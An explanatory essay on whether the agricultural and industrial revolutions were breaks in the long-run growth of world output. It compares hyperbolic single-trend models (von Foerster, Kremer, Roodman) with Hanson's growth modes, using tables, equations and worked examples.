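# Were the agricultural and industrial revolutions breaks in economic growth, or noise around a long-run trend?

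## What the question is and what would count as a break

Economists measure long-run economic growth with gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Over the last twelve thousand years, GWP has grown faster as it has become larger. The agricultural and industrial revolutions stand out in that record, but researchers disagree about whether they changed how growth works or were fluctuations around a trend that was already accelerating.

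The agricultural revolution began about 10,000 years ago, when people in a few regions started to plant crops and keep animals instead of only hunting and gathering. Farming feeds far more people from the same land than foraging, and it ties them to fields and stores of grain, so villages and later cities grew up around it. Farming took thousands of years to spread. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and then spread to other countries. Machines took over work that people had done by hand, coal-fired steam engines replaced muscle, wind and water, and production moved into factories. Earlier ages also had important inventions, but according to the Nobel Prize background paper *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the growth they brought always stopped eventually, whereas after the industrial revolution one innovation kept leading to the next.

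David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built a GWP series from the standard historical estimates of population and income per person in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The table below gives the average growth rate between dates in his series and the doubling time, which is how long output takes to double at that rate.

| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
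|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

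Output rose by only about a quarter in the first five thousand years, so the doubling time for that period is longer than the period itself. Growth did not speed up in every row, and the figures before 1500 are rough reconstructions whose value is disputed. But the overall speed-up does not depend on those figures. If output had always doubled every 19 years, its entire rise from 10,000 BCE to 2019 would have taken about three centuries, so growth must have been much slower for nearly all of that time.

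In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account of the same work, Roodman (2020) asked whether the two revolutions were "major breaks with the past", as people usually think of them, or "mere statistical noise" within a longer pattern. To answer this, we need to know what the longer pattern might be, what a break from it would look like, and how much noise to expect.

### Constant and rising growth rates

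A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so a quantity growing at 1% doubles in 70 years and one growing at 2% doubles in 35. Growth is exponential when the rate stays constant and superexponential when the rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the rate rises as a positive power of the quantity's size. Roodman calls that power B. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is zero, size doesn't affect the rate, so growth is exponential.

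An economy of size 1 that grows at a constant 1% a year reaches size 2 after 69 years, size 4 after 139 and size 8 after 208. If its growth rate in per cent instead always equals its size, it grows at 2% when it reaches size 2 and at 4% when it reaches size 4. It then reaches size 2 after 50 years, size 4 after 75 and size 8 after 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the first 100 years, and the formula gives infinite output at year 100. Any B above zero gives infinite output at some date. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the rule has to fail before that date, if it ever held.

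Growth can speed up forever while output stays finite on every date. This would happen if the growth rate rose by a hundredth of a percentage point every year, regardless of the economy's size.

### Why early output was mostly population

For most of the period in the table, output tracked population closely. The English economist Thomas Malthus explained why in 1798. If the farmers of a valley get a better plough, harvests rise, families eat better and more of their children survive. But the amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and food per person falls again. Population stops growing once income per person is back near subsistence, where births only just replace deaths. The valley then has more people, who are about as poor as people there were before the new plough.

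Economists call an economy that works like this Malthusian. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) argues that population was for so long a reasonable measure of what people could produce because new abilities mostly turned into more people. In Roodman's series, population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, from 4 million to 603 million, while income per person rose from $400 to $658 a year in 1990 dollars. Between 1820 and 2019, population rose only about sevenfold and income per person nearly fourteenfold. Part of the early pattern is assumed, since Roodman set income for 10,000 BCE and earlier at $400, an estimate of bare subsistence.

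The two revolutions look different depending on what one measures. In income per person, the agricultural revolution barely shows up, and the industrial revolution is by far the largest change. The Nobel Prize paper describes almost no growth in British and Swedish incomes from the early fourteenth century to the start of the eighteenth. From the early nineteenth century, many industrial countries settled into growth of almost 2% a year, enough to double a person's income over a working life. Judging by these figures alone, it is hard to call the industrial revolution noise. Roodman, however, asks about total output, which was growing along with population long before incomes rose.

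### Levels, rates and rules

People use the word "break" for at least three things. The first is a jump in the level of output, as when a country finds an oilfield, becomes a tenth richer within a few years, and then goes back to growing at its old rate. The second is a lasting jump in the growth rate. The third is a change in how growth depends on the economy's size, as when an economy that had always grown faster as it got larger reaches a point where size no longer affects its growth.

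A lasting jump in the growth rate does not always mean that the rule governing growth has changed. In the earlier example, the economy's growth rate in per cent equals its size. Suppose that at size 1 a stroke of luck, such as several great inventions close together, doubles its output within a few years. The economy then grows at 2% or more where it used to grow at 1%, and it will never return to the old pace unless it shrinks. A historian would correctly record a jump in the level followed by a lasting jump in the growth rate, even though the rule is the same. If the same luck came to an economy with a fixed growth rate of 1%, growth would drop back to 1% after the burst, so a lasting rise in that economy's growth rate would show that the rule had changed.

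A rule can also change without a jump. If the accelerating economy reached size 4 and then grew at 4% from then on, nobody would notice the change at the time. It would become clear only after decades without the expected acceleration.

The growth rate certainly rose around the industrial revolution. In the table, average growth between 1870 and 1913 is about eleven times the average between 1500 and 1700. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) doubts that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years, but he is confident about this rise. Researchers still disagree about whether the rule changed as well.

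### How large the noise is

Calling an event noise means claiming that chance could easily have produced it without any change in the underlying rule of growth. Testing that claim requires an estimate of how much random shocks typically move output. In Roodman's series, world output in 1820 was $741 billion, but it would have been about $500 billion if growth after 1700 had continued at the average rate of the previous two centuries. A gap this large should almost never occur if shocks typically move output by 10% over such a period, but it would be unremarkable if they typically move it by 40%. The gap to be explained would also be smaller if the rule already included faster growth after 1700.

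Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, points out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, can be made to fit history by adding an error term for whatever the curve gets wrong. Such a description becomes testable only when its author states how the errors behave. The usual assumption is that they average zero and that each is independent of the ones before. A long run of errors on the same side of the curve is then evidence against it, even if each error is small.

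If a model allows shocks large enough to make the industrial revolution ordinary, it must allow them in every other century too, and we should then expect surges and collapses on a similar scale elsewhere in the record. Where growth depends on size, the effects of a shock also persist. Roodman gives the example of an epidemic or a change of climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, along with everything that would have followed from it.

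### What the choice of axes does

Much of the case for treating the revolutions as noise began with a chart, and the same numbers look very different on different axes. Plotted in dollars against calendar years, world output looks like a hockey stick. If output in 2019 were one metre high, output in 1820 would be one centimetre high and output in 1 CE about one millimetre. The agricultural revolution is invisible at this scale. The shape is also no evidence of a break, because exponential growth at a constant rate looks the same over a long enough period.

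A logarithmic vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. World output bends sharply upwards in the last few centuries, which rules out a single constant rate. The bend could be a smooth curve or a corner between two straight stretches, but there are too few early points to tell by eye. The industrial revolution looks dramatic on this chart, with output climbing 18% of the chart's height in less than 2% of its width between 1700 and 1913.

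The chart behind Roodman's question also has a logarithmic scale for time. Its horizontal axis counts the years left until a future date, in his case 2047, and gives the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date the same space as the stretch from 1,000 to 100. Hyperbolic growth is a straight line on such axes, as the example economy shows. It has size 1 with 100 years left, size 2 with 50 left and size 4 with 25 left, so its size doubles each time the remaining time halves. World output since 10,000 BCE lies close to a line of this kind, and Roodman calls the two revolutions "gentle ripples" on this chart.

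They shrink because the axis stretches the recent past and squeezes the distant past. The years from 1700 to 1913 now take up about 16% of the width, roughly nine times their share of the calendar, and still 18% of the height, so the industrial surge runs almost parallel to the diagonal. The five thousand years up to 5000 BCE make up more than 40% of the calendar but get only 9% of the width, which shortens the long flat stretch that makes the later growth of farming populations look sudden.

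The good fit is informative, since exponential growth would not be straight on these axes, but it is weaker evidence about the revolutions. The vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold range, so a doubling of world output takes up only about a fifteenth of the height, and a very large change can look small. A straight line from the first point to the last passes through about $850 billion in 1700, more than twice the $397 billion in Roodman's series. The countdown also needs an end date, and Roodman used the median year in which output becomes infinite in the hyperbolic model he had fitted.

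Plotting growth against the size of the economy avoids having to choose an end date. Hanson, who thought his own choice of 2050 "somewhat arbitrary", drew such a chart alongside his countdown and found it noisier. In *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), the research group AI Impacts plotted doubling times against gross world product and found the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend, though it described its analysis as very crude and took no settled view.

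Paul Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* measures time in doublings of the economy instead of years. In the estimates he used, by the economic historian Brad De Long, successive doublings from the start of the Common Era took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before, and Christiano concluded that the acceleration had been gradual. Doublings are a better unit than years for studying how growth depends on size, because they line up the observations by size. However, they leave only eight observations, and many different rules could fit so few.

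### The three readings

On one view, the growth rate has risen with the size of the world economy for thousands of years, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations around that trend. Hanson instead describes a series of growth modes, each with its own roughly constant rate, and treats the revolutions as transitions between modes. Garfinkel finds very little evidence of a long acceleration before the industrial era and argues that a one-off transition to modern growth explains the record at least as well.

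## The view that growth has followed one accelerating trend

On this view, growth has followed one rule since at least the beginnings of farming: the larger the human economy, the faster it grows. The exact timing of the agricultural and industrial revolutions was a matter of chance, but surges like them were likely sooner or later, because every earlier gain had increased the number of people who could make the next one. The view began in 1960 with an equation that fitted the history of world population. Economists later developed a theory that produces the same equation, and Roodman then added chance to the equation.

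### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published their equation in *Science*. They started from exponential growth, which, as Roodman points out, doesn't require people to affect one another. If two countries that never trade or talk each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that this left out something important about humans. Crowded animals compete for food, but people can communicate and work together against nature, and a larger group may do this better. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with population.

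In Roodman's notation, their equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, dy/dt is its increase per year and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, so B is the scale exponent from the previous section. Starting from size y₀, the solution after t years is

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is positive, the expression in brackets starts above zero and shrinks by the same amount, s·B, every year. When it reaches zero, y becomes infinite. This takes 1/(B × the starting growth rate) years.

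If B = 0.55, an economy that starts out growing at 1% a year becomes infinite after 1/(0.55 × 0.01), or about 182 years. Each doubling in size multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes only 0.68 times as long as the one before. The first takes 58 years, and the next three take 39, 27 and 18. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in the previous section's example. After 178 years, about four years before it becomes infinite, the economy is a thousand times its original size and grows at about 45% a year.

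Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best-fitting value of B was almost exactly 1, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. On this curve, population becomes infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, with Friday 13 November the most likely day. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen and was using the equation to get attention.

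The three researchers also estimated how accurately people in earlier centuries could have predicted the date. By their reckoning, the evidence available to Charlemagne would have put it within 300 years of 2026, that available to Elizabeth I within 110 years, and that available to Napoleon within 30. If the industrial revolution had replaced one rule of growth with another, figures from before it should not have predicted the later population curve so closely. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had such figures, which modern scholars reconstructed, and an error of 300 years is about a quarter of the time between Charlemagne and 2026.

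According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the forecast came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. The disagreement is small, since the formula gives about 5.7 billion people for that year and Roodman's series has 5.6 billion. By 2019 the formula gave more than 20 billion, but the actual population was 7.6 billion because birth rates had fallen. Population could still have followed the curve through both revolutions, even though it clearly left the curve later.

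### People, ideas and land

The equation describes the acceleration but doesn't explain it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the equation from assumptions about farming, births and invention.

His model starts with a world of farmers on a fixed amount of land. Output is Y = A·p^α, where p is population, A is the level of technology and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land.

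Kremer then adds Malthus's assumption that population settles where income per person equals the subsistence level, ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the old standard of living.

In Kremer's model, technology comes from people, each of whom has the same small chance of inventing something, however large the population. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many discoveries. Everyone can use all of these discoveries because ideas are what economists call nonrival. Any number of farmers can copy a new way of ploughing, for example, and the inventor loses nothing when they do. If g is the inventiveness of each person and p is the population, technology grows at the rate g·p.

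Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is g·p/(1−α). Multiplying by p gives the yearly increase:

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is von Foerster's equation with B = 1. Output follows the same equation, because income per person stays at ȳ and output is ȳ times population. If technology had improved at a fixed rate regardless of population, population would have grown exponentially. All of the acceleration comes from the assumption that more people produce more ideas.

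One objection is that some of the most populous countries, such as India and China, were for a long time neither rich nor inventive. Kremer answers that countries borrow inventions from each other. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it could use those made all over the world. The relevant population is therefore everyone whose ideas can eventually spread to one another, even if this takes centuries. He also accepts that poverty may make people less inventive, so a government that raised the birth rate could slow its country's progress. For most of history, though, population grew because technology had already improved, and the extra people were about as well off as their parents.

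Kremer's basic model also assumes that each discovery improves technology by a fixed percentage, but discoveries may become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Following the economist Charles Jones, Kremer considers the case where each discovery instead adds a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of existing knowledge. With α at two-thirds, B then falls from 1 to two-thirds, so an estimate of B well below 1 is compatible with the theory. Growth still accelerates and the formula still reaches infinity, but later.

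The infinity depends on the assumption that population adjusts instantly to what technology can support. In the fuller version of the model, births take time to respond, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes start to rise. Kremer also assumes that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. The model therefore produces a very long period of poverty in which population growth slowly accelerates, then rising incomes, then slowing population growth. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, likewise used a single growth model to match both thousands of years of nearly flat living standards and their dramatic rise within two centuries.

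Roodman found something similar when he simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all grow by reinvesting output. The economy barely changed for a long time and then took off within a few centuries, although its rules stayed the same. A sudden rise after a long standstill is therefore weak evidence that the rules of growth changed. The outcome was also extremely sensitive to the starting values. The economy took off when technology, capital and skills each started at 0.03117 units, but declined forever when they started at 0.03107.

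### Kremer's test on world population

Kremer tested the theory on 38 estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, was 0.03, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. If technology had improved at its own pace regardless of population, growth rates should have had no relation to population size.

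He then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. Using the whole period, and giving more weight to longer intervals because chance averages out over them, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Stopping the data at 1960 raised the estimate to 1.22. Without the weights, he got 1.43 for the whole period and 0.91 for the shorter one. B is clearly above zero in all four estimates, but its value depends on the period and the weighting.

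By Kremer's figures, population growth was already accelerating before the modern era. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

The fit to the early part of the record is nevertheless poor. If the annual growth rate rose by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, population would have needed more than 40,000 years to grow from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1, but it took only 10,000. Population in the first millennia of farming thus grew several times faster than the fitted line implies. This has little effect on the regression because the actual and predicted rates are both tiny fractions of a per cent, so the gap between them is very small compared with the swings of the last few centuries.

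Kremer also tested for a break at the industrial revolution by checking whether separate lines before and after 1800 fit the data much better than a single line. They did not when he used all the data, but they did when he left out the years after 1960, and he thought it plausible that people had become more inventive around 1800. He still preferred a continuous account, arguing that models with a sharp break treat nearly all of history as stagnation, even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass in that time.

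### Regions isolated after the ice age

World population provides only one history, so Kremer compared regions that had developed separately: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had connected them. For thousands of years afterwards, their people had almost no chance to learn from one another. If the regions all began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact with the Americas.

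| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

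This test is weak because it compares only four regions. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match had a 1 in 24 probability of arising by chance. The calculation also assumes that land area is unrelated to anything else that affects progress. But a larger landmass usually has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, so the Old World could have led for those reasons even if the number of inventors had made no difference.

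Kremer's model fits the order of the gaps better than their sizes. His equation produces the Old World's density in 1500 only if growth is about 3.4 percentage points per billion people, more than six times what he found in the world data. Even then, it gives the Americas only 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated figure. Kremer suggests that poor data, differences in land quality and slow communication within regions could explain these discrepancies. A fuller test would follow each region's growth over time, but Roodman judged that the data do not allow it. The estimates for the Americas are too few and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it separately adds little.

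Tasmania also shows that technology can be lost, which Kremer's main equation leaves out. Its people once made bone tools but later lost the ability. A small population can forget techniques faster than it discovers them, causing its technology to decline.

### Roodman's diffusion model

Roodman's model allows for both decline and luck. He posted his paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, but he finished it in June 2020, and its data end in 2019.

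His main complaint about Kremer's method is how it handles chance. Kremer's regression uses the population at one date to predict average growth until the next date, and treats the difference between actual and predicted growth as random error. But if growth depends on size, luck early in an interval changes growth during the rest of it. Suppose a new crop lifts output 10% above its expected path in the first decade of a century. With B = 0.55, the economy then grows at about 1.05% a year instead of 1%, and it pulls further ahead. Because good luck compounds, very large surges are more common than a bell curve of errors would suggest. A method that ignores this will classify surges as breaks too often.

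Roodman therefore lets shocks arrive continuously, using mathematics that economists developed for share prices. His equation for the change in world output Y over a very short time dt is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The term s·Y^(1+B), from von Foerster, represents society reinvesting part of its output in whatever makes it productive. If B is above zero, larger economies gain proportionally more from this reinvestment. The term δ·Y represents depreciation when δ is negative, as tools wear out and people forget techniques. In the final term, dW is a random push independent of every earlier push, and σ sets how strong the pushes are. Each push changes Y, and the growth that follows depends on the new Y.

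Roodman ran the equation twenty times from the output of 10,000 BCE to generate alternative histories. One took off by 3000 BCE, while others had still not taken off by 5000 CE. The tendency to accelerate was the same in every run, so the differences in timing came from chance.

To fit the model, Roodman takes each pair of neighbouring dates in his series and calculates how likely the later figure was, given the earlier one and a trial set of values for s, B, δ and σ. He then searches for the values that make the whole sequence most likely, counting the oldest figures about a third as heavily as the modern ones. The equation applies to gaps of any length, whether ten years or 5,000. He also tested the method on simulated histories in which he already knew B. Its estimates were right on average and varied less than half as much as those from Kremer's method.

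Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It uses 35 observations of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one per decade after 1950 so that short-term booms and slumps do not distort the result. When he used yearly data after 1950, B fell to 0.43. With data going back a million years, he estimated B at 0.52 or 0.63, depending on how he treated the years after 1950. His estimate for population alone was 0.56, about half of Kremer's, though his data include several more decades of slowing population growth.

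*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reaches a similar figure for output by a different method. It finds that world output since about 700 CE has risen roughly with the inverse square of the time left before the curve becomes infinite, which corresponds to B = 0.5. Both results draw on the same tradition of historical estimates, so they are not independent. Bellina and colleagues prefer to explain such curves by the way people combine existing things into new ones. They stress that output becomes infinite only when the mathematics treats time as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, output can become enormous but never infinite on any particular date.

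Roodman estimates depreciation at 0.003% a year, with an uncertainty several times larger than the estimate. Machines and buildings wear out a thousand times faster. He suggests that such a low rate makes sense if ideas are the productive stock that matters in the long run.

Roodman's model appears to fit well overall. Actual output since 10,000 BCE mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this is expected because he fitted the model to the same figures. He also tested a version with no scale effect, in which growth tends towards a constant rate, and decisively rejected it. This result does not count against Hanson's series of growth modes or Garfinkel's one-off transition, because neither involves a single exponential trend.

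The model also works less well over longer periods. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE partly because he thinks the emergence of language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, was a structural break. When he included estimates back to one million BCE, the model implied either a 61% or a 98% chance that humanity would never take off, depending on how he treated recent data. So even the most developed version of the single-trend view covers only the period since language emerged, and it works best when it starts just before farming began.

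Roodman's model may also overstate the role of chance. He chose the form of its random term because it lets him calculate probabilities exactly, and he acknowledges that it may misjudge how random economic history has been. Under this form, shocks become larger as a percentage of output as the economy grows. With his preferred estimates, the typical random movement in a single year is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE, 2.4% in 1700 and 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is far too high, because shocks of that size would have caused frequent collapses, and yearly growth in his own data has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Over the 120 years after 1700, the estimates imply a typical total random movement of about 26%, not counting the effect of shocks on later growth. If the true figure was smaller, the surge in output over those years is harder to attribute to chance.

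### Why constant growth needs a special assumption

Roodman argues that steady growth is a stranger result for a model to produce than output that heads towards infinity, even though economists usually expect a modern economy to settle into steady growth. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, an economy produces output from labour, capital and technology. People can invest some of that output in new capital, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates, which hold the whole economy to a steady pace. Solow took these rates as given and did not claim to explain what set the rate of technological progress.

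Over thousands of years, the assumption of fixed rates is hard to defend. Richer societies can feed more children and support more inventors, so labour and technology should also depend on output. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, so growth is accelerating.

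In the single equation, growth is steady only if B is exactly zero, and nothing in the theory of ideas, births and investment makes zero more likely than nearby values.

Growth can keep accelerating even as research gets harder, because a larger economy can also spend more on research. In Roodman's example economy, growth still tends to accelerate unless each 1% improvement in technology makes further research at least 9% less productive. He estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 that the actual fall is about 3%. This result depends on population continuing to grow when output does. If higher incomes no longer lead families to have more children, one of the main ways that output increases growth disappears.

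The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the most plausible source of steady economic growth, since reproduction has its own biological pace. Roodman replies that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7% a year. This counts against Jones's explanation, but the steady growth is also a problem for Roodman, because his theory predicts acceleration and the United States has been near the technological frontier for much of that time. The theoretical argument makes an accelerating trend reasonable to expect over the long run, but it cannot establish that B was above zero in any particular period. The same kind of model also allows an economy to shrink if it starts too small or uses up its natural resources.

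## The view that history is a series of growth modes

Steady growth is hard for the accelerating-trend view to explain. In the model that Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed between 1998 and 2000, growth is normally steady and rarely accelerates. He argues that only a handful of the thousands of large changes in the world economy were fundamental, and that the rest either had little effect on growth or were bound to happen in some similar form at about the same time. In each growth mode, one way of producing things dominates and determines how fast the economy grows.

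Parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole. A new bicycle industry might double its sales every year, but only until most people who want a bicycle have one. Nearly all fast-growing activities slow down in this way as the size of the economy around them limits their growth. Very rarely, one changes the rest of the economy so deeply that it can keep growing as fast even after it has become most of the economy. Total growth then speeds up to match it.

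### A small fast sector inside a large slow one

The simplest version of the model adds up sectors that each grow at their own constant rate:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Y is world output after t years, each c is a sector's starting output, and each D is its doubling time. Suppose a farming sector starts with an output of 1,000 and grows at 0.1% a year, while an industrial sector starts with an output of 1 and grows at 2% a year. Farming output doubles about every 700 years and industrial output about every 35.

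| Year | Industry's share of output | Growth of the whole economy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| 200 | 4.3% | 0.18% |
| 300 | 23% | 0.54% |
| 364 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 400 | 67% | 1.37% |
| 500 | 93% | 1.87% |
| 600 | 99% | 1.98% |

The economy's growth rate barely changes for two centuries and then rises more than sevenfold over the next two, even though each sector grows at a constant rate. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their shares of output, so it rises as industry's share rises.

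The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found that if every group grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of the total rises at a speed equal to the variance of the groups' rates. *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity* derives this result. With two sectors, the variance is greatest when each produces half of the output. In the example, this happens in year 364, when the total growth rate was rising by about 0.9 percentage points per century, compared with less than 0.004 points per century in year 0.

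If each sector grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of their total rises at a pace equal to the variance of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by sector size. A variance can't be negative, so total growth can never slow down. In Hanson's model, every slowdown in the historical record must therefore be noise, including the ones in the first millennium and after 1973.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

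In a plain sum, farming and industry grow side by side without affecting each other. Hanson prefers a version in which they can interact. It combines the outputs of two modes, x and y, with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, C is the sum of the two modes. If a is very large, C nearly equals whichever mode is larger, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. If a is close to zero, the modes strongly reinforce each other, and the changeover is very slow. To include a third mode, Hanson combines hunting with farming and then combines the result with industry.

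The growth rate of C is again an average of the two modes' rates, but the weight on the new mode is now y^a/(x^a + y^a). The ratio of the new mode's weight to the old one's grows a times as fast as in the plain sum, so the transition takes 1/a times as long. In the example, industry's weight takes 231 years to rise from 10% to 90% when a is 1. It would take 96 years if a were 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, and about 2,500 years if a were 0.094, his estimate for the arrival of industry.

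Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farmers adopted much of the technology that industry developed.

### The fitted modes

Hanson fitted both versions to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE. Most came from De Long, but for the period before 10,000 BCE Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in two million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. The growth rate of the hunting mode is therefore estimated from very few numbers.

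| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve Hanson could find. The largest errors come from swings lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which neither curve is meant to capture.

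These figures come from the May 2000 version. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson describes the same four-term sum and three CES modes. He writes that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. The May estimates are roughly similar. In the CES fit, hunting multiplied output by about 480 and farming by about 190. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming.

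If a new mode grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy, historians should be able to find it there before it takes over. Hanson's candidate is science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. At that time, world output took around a century to double. He suggests that the industrial mode may be distinctive because knowledge spreads through networks of specialists who write to each other, instead of through the slow movement of seeds and tools from place to place. He calls the evidence weak, and it is, because different measures of science grow at different speeds. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so it was easy to find a measure that matched some doubling time between 6 and 20 years.

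### Why industry arrives so late

In the CES fit, industry overtakes the older modes only in 2020, about two and a half centuries after the industrial revolution began. Hanson accepts that this rules out a literal reading of the labels, since much of the twentieth century's non-farm economy would have to belong to the older mode. The formula also makes a literal reading difficult. When x and y are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times either of them, or about 1,600 times when a is 0.094, so x and y could not be the outputs of farms and factories recorded in national accounts.

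The late date and the very short doubling time are linked. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson explains that the economy is still in the middle of a long transition, so its actual growth is an average of the old rate and the new one. With the two rates weighted equally in 2020, output should grow by 5.7% a year, doubling about every 12.5 years. In Roodman's series it grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Part of the gap comes from the data, because output rose 37-fold over the twentieth century in Hanson's series but only about 17-fold in Roodman's.

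The plain sum gives more believable dates, but only if it includes the unnamed mode that doubles every 58 years. Hanson finds this mode hard to interpret. When he left it out, the fit became visibly much worse, and he concludes that it is there only because growth rose more gradually than a direct switch from farming to industry would allow. Nothing in the fit supports reading it as an early industrial mode of coal and steam rather than as a smooth acceleration.

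Both results show that a sharp switch from farming to industry doesn't fit world output. The model needs either an extra mode or a transition that lasts for centuries. In the CES fit, industry's weight rises from 10% around 1806 to 90% around 2234. A transition this slow is a weak kind of break, since growth keeps accelerating throughout the period with the best data.

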